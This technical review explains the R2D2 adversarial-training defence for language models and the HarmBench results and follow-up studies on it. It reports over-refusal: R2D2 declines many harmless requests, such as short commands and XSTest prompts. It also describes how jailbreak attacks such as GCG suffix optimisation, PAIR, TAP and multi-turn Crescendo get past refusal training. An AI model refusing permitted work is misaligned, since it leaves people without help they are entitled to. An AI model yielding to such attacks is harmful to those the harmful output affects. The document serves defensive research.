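# R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense): adversarial training of language models to refuse harmful requests

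## Jailbreaks and adversarial training before R2D2

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) is a method for fine-tuning a language model to keep refusing harmful requests when someone tries to trick it into complying. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, several of whom worked at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, introduced it in *HarmBench* (February 2024), along with a benchmark of the same name. R2D2 combines the safety training that developers give chatbots with adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks generated against it. Both are older than R2D2, and researchers had developed adversarial training mostly for image classifiers.

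### How chat models learn to refuse

A language model fresh from pre-training simply continues text, and it will often continue a harmful request as readily as any other. Developers add refusal afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) they collect example conversations and adjust the model's weights so that the example answers become more probable. If some of the examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, the model learns to refuse along with everything else. The training minimises

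$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities the model assigns, $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the answer (a token is a word or a piece of one), and $\mathcal{D}$ for the mixture of ordinary and refusal examples. The refusals can be a small part of the mixture. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, gives a share of about 5% as often enough for safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. Developers usually follow SFT with preference-based training such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which raises the probability of answers that human raters prefer.

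According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), this meant that for its first years ChatGPT either complied in full or refused outright. For GPT-5, OpenAI later multiplied a safety score for the answer by a helpfulness score instead, so a partial but safe answer can earn a high reward. R2D2 belongs to the earlier period and tries to strengthen outright refusal.

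Refusal learned this way depends mostly on the first few words of the answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, 330 harmful instructions, and it began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. They then forced the base version of the same model, which has had no safety training, to begin its answers with a short apology and refusal. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they instead supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, safety-trained models went from almost never giving harmful answers to giving them more than half the time.

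Their explanation is that neither stage of training gives the model much practice at refusing after it has started to comply. People who write SFT examples don't write answers that do this. In RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the bad continuations that would be penalized. Newer training methods have not obviously fixed the general problem. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three post-training methods on three open models and found that none could spread refusal beyond a few fragile components while also preserving general capability and keeping the behaviour easy to correct.

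### Jailbreaks and the GCG objective

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. People wrote the early ones by hand, which took patience and some ingenuity. Automated search had worked poorly, largely because text is discrete, so an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount the way they can change a pixel's brightness.

That changed in July 2023, when Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. The attacker leaves the harmful request as it is and appends a string of tokens to it. The search looks for the string that makes the model most likely to begin its answer with a chosen compliant sentence, the target string. Writing $t$ for the target string and $x$ for the whole prompt, the loss is

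$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GCG}}(x) = -\log p_\theta(t \mid x).$$

The loss is about 6.9 when the model gives the target string a probability of 0.001, and about 0.7 when the probability is 0.5. At each step, the algorithm uses the model's gradients to shortlist token swaps likely to lower the loss, computes the true loss for a sample of them, and keeps the best one.

The objective targets only a compliant opening, on the assumption that the model will then continue in the same vein. Qi and colleagues' findings about where refusal occurs in a response make this likely. On Vicuna, an open chat model, Zou and colleagues elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. Prompts they had optimised on open models also worked on closed models whose internals they could not access, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though only 2.1% on Claude.

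### HarmBench and the attack success rate

Other attacks followed quickly, and their inventors mostly evaluated them with their own tests. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in the earlier literature. They also found that the number of tokens the model generates before its answer is graded, which nobody had standardised, could change measured success by up to 30%. HarmBench was their attempt to standardise evaluation.

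It consists of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only, and the text-only ones fall into three groups:

- 200 standard behaviours, which are short self-contained requests of the kind earlier datasets used.
- 100 contextual behaviours, which come with a passage of background that the request refers to. These are meant to be harder to satisfy with a search engine. One of the researchers spent ten minutes searching for each of 20 sampled behaviours and found answers to none, against about half for two older datasets.
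- 100 copyright behaviours, which ask for the text of protected books or lyrics.

The remaining 110 involve images and are not covered below. Developers of attacks and defences may tune on 100 of the 510 behaviours and must leave the other 410 for testing.

A test case is one attack prompt aimed at one behaviour. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases that work. For a behaviour $y$, an attack method $g$ that produces test cases $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and a target model $f$,

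$$\text{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big).$$

Here $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's answer, cut off after $T$ tokens (HarmBench uses 512), and $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The model always picks its most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time.

GCG's success rate against Llama 2 7B Chat varies widely by type of behaviour. With one test case per behaviour, the published percentages correspond to 69 successes on the 200 standard behaviours, 58 on the 100 contextual ones and 3 on the 100 copyright ones. The total is 130 out of 400, an ASR of 32.5%.

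Part of that gap comes from the grading. For standard and contextual behaviours, the classifier is a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B model that agrees with human labels about 93% of the time. It counts a clear attempt as a success even if, for example, the code has bugs. For copyright, a separate program checks whether the protected text appears in the answer, so a model that tries to recite a song but gets it wrong scores as safe.

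Mazeika and colleagues ran 16 text methods. One of these, Direct Request, submits the harmful request without any attack. Most of the rest fall into three types.

Token-level optimisation methods, such as GCG, search over individual tokens to make a target string more probable. They generally need the model's weights, and the resulting prompts tend to contain gibberish. Other methods use a second language model to write the prompts in ordinary language. Two of these, PAIR and TAP, revise their attempts based on the target's replies. Attackers can also insert the request into human-written templates collected from the internet. AutoDAN fits more than one category because it starts from handwritten prompts and evolves them automatically.

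| Attack type | HarmBench methods | Example | ASR, Llama 2 7B Chat | ASR, Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level optimisation | GCG (three versions), PEZ, GBDA, UAT, AutoPrompt | GCG | 32.5% | 65.5% |
| Rewriting by another language model | PAIR, TAP (two versions), PAP, Zero-Shot, Stochastic Few-Shot | PAIR | 9.3% | 53.5% |
| Human-written templates | Human Jailbreaks | Human Jailbreaks | 0.8% | 39.0% |
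| None (baseline) | Direct Request | Direct Request | 0.8% | 24.3% |

The Llama 2 chat models had gone through several rounds of manual red teaming, in which people attack a model before release to find its faults. They were the strongest existing defence against GCG, but GCG attacks still succeeded about a third of the time.

### Adversarial training, from images to text

The obvious response to an automated attack is to train on it. For image classifiers this was already the standard defence, and its usual formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

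$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is one of $n$ training images, $y_i$ is its correct label, $L$ is the classifier's loss, and $\delta_i$ is a small change to the pixels from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. The inner maximisation plays the attacker's role by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then finds weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, the trainer alternates between the two, attacking each batch of images with a few gradient steps and then updating the weights on the altered images.

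Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Under a 20-step attack, it classified 45.8% correctly, a large improvement over ordinarily trained networks, which score about zero.

Adversarial training was also slow, because an attack of $K$ gradient steps makes training take roughly $K+1$ times as long. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) removed most of this overhead by computing the gradients for the weights and the image in a single backward pass and updating both together. To give each image several attack steps, their method repeats every batch a few times in a row and makes correspondingly fewer passes over the dataset. The attack on each new batch starts from the perturbation left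 over from the last one. On CIFAR10, their network trained in 785 minutes, against 5,418 for the standard method, and was about as accurate under attack (46.8% against 45.8%).

How much of this carries over to chatbots is less clear than the shared name suggests. An image attack makes a bounded change that preserves the meaning, so a picture of a cat should still be labelled "cat". Adversarial training then makes the classifier smooth, meaning that its output stays the same when the input changes slightly. Someone jailbreaking a chatbot can use any input, however long or strange, that produces the harmful output. Mazeika and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training against jailbreaks as restricting what a generative model may output. This looks like the harder goal, because the set $\mathcal{S}$ in the formula becomes every possible prompt, and a trainer can sample only a small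 part of it.

### The state of things in late 2023

The first serious attempt at adversarial training on a chat model went badly. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) wanted to generate new attacks during training but concluded that this was "computationally infeasible". An image attack can succeed with a single gradient computation, whereas GCG needed thousands of model evaluations and could take hours to produce one attack string. Mazeika and colleagues later reported that GCG took 20 minutes per test case for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, generating a batch of eight new test cases would take 160 minutes of GPU time before the first weight update.

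So Jain and colleagues used a fixed set of human-written harmful prompts instead. They fine-tuned LLaMA-1-7B on Alpaca, a set of mostly harmless instructions, and 20% of the time substituted a harmful prompt with a refusal as the correct answer. Attacks succeeded 96% of the time with or without the harmful prompts, and 95% of the time when training started from an already fine-tuned model. They also tried adding a step that pushed the model away from the harmful answers in the dataset, but the model then replied to most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". When they used less of it, the model repeated a single token. A plausible explanation is that the penalty has no lower bound, so the optimiser can keep lowering the probability of an answer indefinitely.

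This is weaker evidence against adversarial training than it looks. Even without an attack, the best of these models complied with 89% of harmful requests, so it had barely learned to refuse. Also, no one had optimised the training prompts against the model, and that optimisation is what makes adversarial training work for images.

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, came closer that November. It used two copies of a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, one as the attacker and the other as the target. In each round the attacker wrote new prompts resembling those that had worked before, and the target answered them. The attacker was then trained on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, and the target on its answers that were both safe and helpful. After four rounds, the share of unsafe answers on the paper's own test set had dropped from 31.4% to 4.8%, according to the same automatic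 scorer that had selected the training data. Human raters saw a smaller drop, from 17.2% to 8.0%. Helpfulness held up, apart from a 3–4% drop on one of the two test sets.

Ge and colleagues stopped at four rounds because only about 10% of the attacker's new prompts still worked, which left it few successes to learn from. Four rounds is few compared with adversarial training on images, where the attacks change with every batch. MART's attacks were also all of the rewriting type. When Ge and colleagues replaced their attacker model with GCG, its suffixes were most effective in the first round and lost their effectiveness after one round of safety tuning, presumably because gibberish suffixes are easy to recognise. Training on those suffixes did little to improve the model's behaviour on harmful prompts in plain language.

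By the end of 2023, neither group had trained a chat model against a strong gradient-based attack that kept adapting throughout training. The main obstacle was the amount of compute GCG needs, which R2D2 reduces by storing test cases and improving them a little at a time.

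## How R2D2 trains a model, and its first results

R2D2 runs GCG inside the training loop, so some of the attack prompts change before every weight update. Mazeika and colleagues chose GCG because it was the most effective attack they had found on robust models such as Llama 2. To keep the computation manageable, they carried unfinished attacks over from one batch to the next, an idea taken from Shafahi and colleagues' work on images.

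### The training loop

Training starts with a pool of $N$ test cases. Each test case is a pair $(x_i, t_i)$, where $x_i$ is an attack prompt and $t_i$ is its target string. The pool persists for the whole run, and each iteration works like this:

1. Sample $n$ test cases from the pool at random.
2. Run $m$ steps of GCG on each of them against the current model, and keep the improved prompts.
3. Compute two safety losses on the improved prompts and an SFT loss on ordinary conversations.
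4. Add up the losses and update the weights once.
5. After every $L$ iterations, reset a random $K$% of the pool.

The resets are there to make the test cases more diverse. Without them, GCG would spend the whole run polishing the same prompts.

In the published run, each iteration samples 8 of 180 test cases, so GCG updates a given case about once every 22 iterations. The model's weights change at every iteration, so R2D2 depends on them changing slowly enough that a few GCG steps can adapt an old test case to the current model.

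R2D2's attack and training objective are slightly mismatched. In adversarial training on images, the attacker raises the loss on the correct answer in any way it can. GCG instead aims for one particular bad answer. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) observe in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that one could also search for prompts that make the refusal as unlikely as possible, and train the refusal on those. R2D2 uses the same GCG prompts both to train the refusal and to make the bad answer less likely.

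### The losses

The away loss directly opposes GCG, and the toward loss trains the model to answer the same prompt with a fixed refusal:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(t_i \mid x_i)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x_i).$$

R2D2 minimises the sum of these two losses and the SFT loss, with equal weight on all three. It uses the same refusal string for every prompt. When Xhonneux and colleagues reused HarmBench's training data for their own method, their refusal string was "Sorry, I can't do that."

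Suppose GCG has pushed the probability of the target string up to 0.9. The away loss is then $-\log 0.1$, or about 2.30. If training brings the probability down to 0.1, the away loss falls to $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.11. The toward loss depends on the probability of the refusal, but an answer can't open with both strings, so a target probability of 0.9 leaves at most 0.1 for the refusal. This puts a floor under the toward loss:

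| Probability of target string | GCG loss | Away loss | Lowest possible toward loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The away loss alone would not teach the model to refuse. Once the target string's probability falls to 0.1, the away loss is already small, and the remaining 0.9 could be on a refusal, gibberish, or a compliant answer that opens with different words. If the refusal had a probability of only 0.001 at that point, the toward loss would still be 6.9.

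The toward loss alone would treat every alternative to refusing as equally bad. If the refusal has a probability of 0.5, the toward loss is 0.69 however the remaining probability is distributed. The away loss is also 0.69 if the target string takes all of the remainder, but zero if it takes none. The away loss also acts on every token of the target string, so it makes the model somewhat less likely to finish a compliant sentence it has started. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary safety training gives models little training in breaking off a compliant answer.

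If R2D2 used both safety losses without the SFT loss, the model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues found the SFT loss necessary for this reason. The SFT loss is also needed to train the model to hold a conversation, because R2D2 starts from a model that has only been pre-trained. Training with the SFT loss alone would produce an ordinary chatbot with little or no safety training.

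This form of away loss has the advantage that it can't go below zero. Jain and colleagues' penalty had no such floor, which may be why their model broke down. R2D2's away loss fades out instead. Its gradient with respect to the log-probability of the target string has size

$$\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the target string. This is 9 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.11 when $p$ is 0.1, so the push is 81 times weaker once the attack has mostly stopped working.

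Xhonneux and colleagues tried this away loss with continuous attacks, which shift the model's internal numerical vectors directly instead of choosing words, and could not find a model that was robust and still somewhat useful. They instead minimised $\log p$ itself, with a cut-off to stop it from falling without limit. The away loss may have failed because continuous attacks can push $p$ very close to 1, where R2D2's gradient becomes enormous (999 when $p$ is 0.999). A few steps of GCG would rarely raise $p$ that far. Their set-up also differed from R2D2's in other ways, so this result doesn't show that the loss was a mistake in R2D2.

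### Settings and cost

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B, an open model from Mistral AI. They built on the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) code that Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) had used in *Zephyr* to turn the same base model into a chatbot, Zephyr 7B. The training conversations came from UltraChat, a dataset of 1.47 million dialogues that GPT-3.5 Turbo generated on 30 topics. Tunstall and colleagues kept about 200,000 of these after filtering for helpfulness.

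| Setting | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | $M$ | 500 |
| Test cases in the pool | $N$ | 180 |
| Test cases sampled per iteration | $n$ | 8 |
| GCG steps on each sampled case | $m$ | 5 |
| Share of the pool reset each time | $K$ | 20% |
| Iterations between resets | $L$ | 50 |

The run took 16 hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, or 128 A100-hours, and included $500 \times 8 = 4{,}000$ updates to test cases. A GCG attack from scratch takes 20 minutes, so 4,000 of them would take 80,000 minutes, or about 1,333 A100-hours, not counting the training itself. The persistent pool therefore reduced the run's compute by at least a factor of ten.

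The saving makes the attacks weaker. The run performs five GCG steps per update, for a total of 20,000. Nine resets before the final weight update each replace 36 test cases, so the run goes through about 504 test cases. Each case gets about 40 GCG steps on average, while the model keeps changing. It's unclear how much more robust the model would have become with stronger attacks.

In February 2024, the Center for AI Safety released the trained weights for anyone to download as *zephyr_7b_r2d2* (2024). This made it easy for other researchers to test attacks on R2D2.

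### Results on HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues tested the model with all 16 text attack methods in the benchmark. The table compares its attack success rate (ASR) on all 400 text behaviours with the rates for Zephyr 7B and Llama 2 7B Chat. Llama 2 7B Chat was the smallest of the models that had resisted GCG best until then.

| Method | R2D2 | Zephyr 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 5.5% | 69.5% | 32.5% |
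| GCG (Multi) | 4.9% | 62.5% | 21.2% |
| GCG (Transfer) | 0.0% | 61.1% | 19.7% |
| PEZ | 2.9% | 62.5% | 1.8% |
| GBDA | 0.2% | 62.8% | 1.4% |
| UAT | 0.0% | 62.3% | 4.5% |
| AutoPrompt | 5.5% | 60.5% | 15.3% |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | 43.5% | 62.0% | 4.3% |
| Zero-Shot | 7.2% | 60.0% | 2.0% |
| PAIR | 48.0% | 58.8% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 60.8% | 66.5% | 9.3% |
| TAP (Transfer) | 54.3% | 69.3% | 7.8% |
| PAP | 24.3% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
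| AutoDAN | 17.0% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Direct Request | 14.2% | 65.8% | 0.8% |
| Average | 18.9% | 62.3% | 8.4% |

GCG succeeded on 278 of the 400 behaviours against Zephyr and on 22 against R2D2. (HarmBench's text gives GCG's success rate against R2D2 as 5.9%, while its tables give 5.5% on all behaviours and 6.3% on the test behaviours.) Mazeika and colleagues also tracked GCG's progress during its search and found that it never reached a low loss against R2D2. The attack was therefore failing at its own objective, rather than producing compliant openings that trailed off into refusals.

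R2D2 resisted the other token-level methods about as well as it resisted GCG. Its average ASR over all seven, including GCG, is 2.7%, compared with 13.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2 did worse than Llama 2 against the six methods that use another language model to write the prompts, averaging 39.7% compared with 5.9%. TAP worked nearly as well on R2D2 as on Zephyr. The TAP (Transfer) result is perhaps more worrying, because its prompts came from attacks developed against GPT-4 and succeeded on R2D2 more than half the time without being adapted to it.

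The copyright behaviours make these numbers look better than they are. They make up a quarter of all the behaviours, and every attack has a low success rate on them with any 7-billion-parameter model, probably because small models have memorised too little of the protected text to reproduce it. Without them, TAP's success rate is 77.0% on R2D2 and 85.7% on Zephyr.

The main pattern held up in a later test. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, ran R2D2 on HarmBench prompts as a baseline for a rival defence. They measured an ASR of 7.8% for GCG, 59.9% for PAIR and 16.5% for plain requests, close to the original figures of 7.0%, 60.7% and 16.7% (excluding copyright prompts). The two papers share several researchers, so this is not a fully independent check.

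Zephyr is an easy baseline to beat, because Tunstall and colleagues trained it to be helpful and explicitly left safety aside. It complied with about two thirds of the plain requests, and any training on refusals would have lowered that rate. The comparison doesn't include a model trained to refuse the same requests without GCG, so the effect of the attacks can't be separated from the effect of ordinary refusal training.

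Llama 2 refused more than 99% of plain requests, far more than R2D2 did, yet GCG succeeded against it about six times as often. So R2D2's resistance to GCG probably comes from the adversarial part of its training, since a strong habit of refusing plain requests didn't give Llama 2 the same resistance. Llama 2's safety training still produced better overall robustness. In HarmBench's tables, all three sizes of Llama 2 Chat had a lower average attack success rate than R2D2, and no other open model did.

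### Contextual behaviours

R2D2's results look quite different once they are split by type of behaviour:

| Method | Standard | Contextual | Copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Request | 1.0% | 48.0% | 7.0% |
| GCG | 0.0% | 21.0% | 1.0% |
| AutoDAN | 10.5% | 43.0% | 4.0% |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | 47.0% | 69.0% | 11.0% |
| PAIR | 57.5% | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| TAP | 76.5% | 78.0% | 12.0% |

On standard behaviours, R2D2 almost never complied with a plain request. On contextual behaviours, which come with background text, it complied 48.0% of the time, compared with 3.0% for Llama 2 7B Chat.

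The GCG row is stranger, because GCG only adds a suffix to the plain request and so should do at least as well as the request alone. Adding the suffix raised the contextual ASR from 3.0% to 58.0% on Llama 2 7B Chat, but lowered it from 48.0% to 21.0% on R2D2.

Weaker token-level methods lowered the attack success rate even more. GBDA and UAT, which also append an optimised suffix, succeeded 0.8% and 0.0% of the time against R2D2 on contextual behaviours. Against Zephyr they made little difference, succeeding 81.0% and 77.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% for plain requests.

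R2D2 probably learned, in part, to refuse text that looks like an attack. The safety losses were computed on prompts that GCG had optimized, and the UltraChat conversations contained nothing similar, so a string of odd tokens reliably indicated that the model should refuse. Mazeika and colleagues don't draw this inference, but Stochastic Few-Shot offers some further support for it. Like GCG, this method favours prompts that make the target string more probable, but its prompts are in ordinary language. It succeeded on 43.5% of all behaviours, against 5.5% for GCG, which suggests that the form of the prompt mattered more than the objective used to find it.

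R2D2 also learned to recognise short harmful requests without a suffix, since it refused 99% of the plain standard requests. This ability apparently carried over less well to longer prompts with background material, and hardly at all to requests that another language model had reworded.

### Effect on general ability

Mazeika and colleagues used MT-Bench to check whether R2D2 could still hold a useful conversation. The benchmark consists of two-turn questions on subjects such as writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. R2D2 scored 6.0, compared with 5.4 for Koala 13B, an older and larger open chatbot; 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2; and 7.34 for Zephyr 7B. Mazeika and colleagues treated Mistral Instruct as the natural comparison and concluded that R2D2 had preserved general performance.

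That conclusion depends on a low score for Mistral Instruct. Mistral AI's *La Plateforme* (2023), which introduced version 0.2, gives it 7.6 on MT-Bench. Zou and colleagues later also reported 7.60 for Mistral Instruct in their circuit-breakers paper, and 6.00 for R2D2, which makes the gap 1.6 points instead of 0.5. They also found that R2D2 scored lower on Open LLM, a collection of standard academic tests, with 61.2 against Mistral Instruct's 65.4.

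Neither comparison isolates R2D2's effect on the MT-Bench score, though. After SFT, Zephyr went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two candidate answers. Tunstall and colleagues considered this step critical to Zephyr's results, but R2D2 used only the SFT part of the recipe. Mistral Instruct had its own fine-tuning, and Mistral AI lists DPO among the techniques it had been working on. The lack of preference training therefore probably explains some of R2D2's lower score. A fair test would compare R2D2 with the same base model after only the same SFT, but HarmBench doesn't report an MT-Bench score for such a model.

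Mazeika and colleagues noted that R2D2 helped least against attacks unlike the one used in training, such as PAIR, TAP and Stochastic Few-Shot. They concluded that adversarial training may need to include several kinds of attack for the robustness to generalise.

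## What later tests found: unfamiliar attacks and over-refusal

In April 2024, two months after HarmBench appeared, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) reported a 100% ASR on R2D2, using prompts unlike those in its training. This was an adaptive attack, one designed for the specific model being attacked. HarmBench's average of 18.9% comes from a standard set of methods. Some of these optimise their prompts against the target, but nobody had redesigned the methods to account for R2D2's training.

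### Attacks unlike the one in training

Other researchers ran standard attacks on the weights that the Center for AI Safety released. *MixAT* (2025), which introduces a rival training method, reports results on 40 non-copyright HarmBench behaviours. GCG failed on all 40. PAP, which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques, succeeded on 65.0%, and human-written templates on 45.0%. At least one attack worked on 31 of the 40 (77.5%).

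Success rates for the same attack vary a lot between papers. PAIR succeeded 7.5% of the time in *MixAT* and 60.0% of the time in tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, though both used 40 behaviours. In HarmBench, it succeeded 60.7% of the time, excluding the copyright behaviours. The choice of language model to write PAIR's prompts might explain much of the gap. In all three papers, at least one rewriting attack succeeded on most behaviours: TAP in HarmBench, PAIR in Xhonneux and colleagues' tests, and PAP in *MixAT*.

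R2D2's training loop can use attacks other than GCG. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) replaced GCG with SimpleAdaptive, an attack from Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion that combines a handwritten template with an optimised suffix. They applied this version to three chat models with 0.5, 1.6 and 4 billion parameters, all of which had been easy to jailbreak. The average ASR across 12 attack methods fell from 58% to 10%. SimpleAdaptive stopped working, and most of the token-level attacks nearly did.

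PAIR still succeeded 21% of the time and PAP 19%. Wang and colleagues treat this as a failure to generalise, but their baseline figures for the three models average 81% for PAIR and 50% for PAP, so both success rates fell by more than half. In HarmBench, PAIR's success rate was 58.8% on Zephyr and 48.0% on R2D2. The models and questions differ, so this is only weak evidence that training against an attack written partly in ordinary language protects better against attacks that rewrite the request.

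The clear failure was against Crescendo, an attack that starts with a harmless conversation and moves towards the harmful request over several turns. Its ASR averaged about 43% before training and hardly changed afterwards. This isn't surprising if every attack in the training pool is a single message, because the model isn't trained to refuse a request that builds up gradually.

### Over-refusal in the released model

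HarmBench tested R2D2's usefulness with MT-Bench, which doesn't specifically measure refusals of harmless requests. To measure these, Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests, such as "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake", in the same commanding style as HarmBench's harmful ones. Zephyr answered all 40, and R2D2 answered 17 (42.5%).

*MixAT* reports slightly worse figures, with R2D2 answering 30.0% of the same requests. On XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, R2D2 answered 33.6%, compared with 98.8% for Zephyr.

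Grammar seems to be part of the cause of R2D2's over-refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" HarmBench's behaviours tend to be commands, so during training a short command would have been a good sign that the model should refuse. They saw the same pattern with a harmful request, but politeness did not generally get around the defence. A politely worded version of HarmBench had an attack success rate of 12.5% on R2D2, against 52.5% on Zephyr.

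Academic tests can miss this problem because they usually leave out the chat template, the markers that normally surround each message to show a chat model who is speaking. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, R2D2 did about as well as Zephyr without the template (61.7% against 60.3%). With the template, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions, while Zephyr refused none.

### Retraining R2D2 and testing it along the way

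These tests all used the released weights, so they cover only one finished model. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, trained Mistral 7B again and tested it at several points during training. They did one run with R2D2 and another with plain SFT on the same conversations, using the same number of steps and random seed. HarmBench's MT-Bench results don't include this comparison.

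The R2D2 run took 187 GPU-hours on H100s, and the SFT run took about 2 on A800s. R2D2 used 86 times as much GPU time, and the gap in computation is even larger because the H100 is faster.

Lan and colleagues tested R2D2 with GCG in two ways. In the replayed version, they generated attack prompts from one checkpoint and reused them on all the others, which makes the checkpoints easy to compare. In the regenerated version, they ran GCG afresh against each checkpoint, as a real attacker with access to the weights would. They also counted full and partial refusals of XSTest's safe prompts, and had three people grade answers to 60 ordinary requests without knowing which checkpoint had written each answer.

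| Measure | R2D2, step 50 | R2D2, step 250 | R2D2, step 500 | SFT, step 50 | SFT, step 250 | SFT, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, replayed GCG | 0% | 3.5% | 25.0% | 50.5% | 58.8% | 57.8% |
| ASR, regenerated GCG | 0% | 41.5% | 61.3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ASR, regenerated AutoDAN | 0% | 15.8% | 27.0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 100% | 66.4% | 22.8% | 6.4% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
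| Fully helpful answers | 0% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 28.3% | 21.7% |
| At least partly helpful answers | 0% | 63.3% | 86.7% | 93.3% | 98.3% | 100% |

At step 50, R2D2 had an ASR of zero in the first three rows of the table, but it also refused every safe prompt in XSTest and all 60 ordinary requests, including everyday questions and writing tasks. ASR counts only harmful answers, so a model that refused every message would also score zero.

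It had reached this state by step 30. A likely reason is that one fixed refusal is much easier to learn than conversation, so the safety losses take effect well before the SFT loss does.

As the model became more useful, it also became easier to attack. Most of this did not show up at first in tests with replayed prompts, which succeeded on 14 of 400 behaviours at step 250, while regenerated prompts succeeded on 166. By step 500, regenerated GCG prompts succeeded on 245, not far below the 278 that HarmBench reported for Zephyr.

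It's therefore unclear whether R2D2 still gave this model any useful protection against GCG at the end of training. Replayed attacks succeeded less than half as often on the R2D2 model as on the SFT model, which suggests that it did. But Lan and colleagues didn't regenerate attacks against the SFT model, so there is no SFT figure to compare with the 61.3%.

R2D2 also reduces helpfulness less at step 500 than the earlier checkpoints might suggest. It gave 15 fully helpful answers out of 60, and SFT gave 13. The two-answer difference means very little, but both models were mediocre assistants after 500 steps of this training, so the low score isn't specific to R2D2. R2D2's remaining disadvantage was that it refused 13.3% of the ordinary requests, while SFT refused none.

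### The conflict over GCG

The 61.3% is hard to reconcile with HarmBench, where GCG succeeded against R2D2 only 5.5% of the time. Both results cover 400 behaviours and come from attacks optimised against the model under test, and both papers describe 500 steps of training.

An error in HarmBench's evaluation is an unlikely explanation. In the tests by Xhonneux and colleagues and in *MixAT*, GCG failed against the released weights on all 40 behaviours. If GCG's true success rate were 61.3%, 40 failures out of 40 would be practically impossible. The two training runs therefore seem to have produced quite different models.

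Over-refusal can't account for the whole difference, because the released model looks much more robust than Lan and colleagues' model at a similar level of over-refusal. Both refused 66.4% of XSTest prompts, the released model in *MixAT* and Lan and colleagues' model at step 250. Regenerated GCG succeeded against the step-250 checkpoint 41.5% of the time. The two groups may have counted refusals differently.

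There are several known or possible differences between the runs:

- **Adapters.** Lan and colleagues trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's attention layers, and left the original weights alone. HarmBench's algorithm updates the model's own weights. Their learning rate was also a tenth of the one Xhonneux and colleagues used when training adapters for their own method.
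- **Loss weights.** Lan and colleagues gave the away and toward losses a weight of 0.5 each, while HarmBench's formula gives all three losses equal weight. This may not be a real difference, because Xhonneux and colleagues also used 0.5 and attributed the choice to HarmBench.
- **Away loss.** HarmBench's formula uses the probability of the whole target string. Lan and colleagues applied the loss to each token separately and switched it off for tokens with a probability below $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%.
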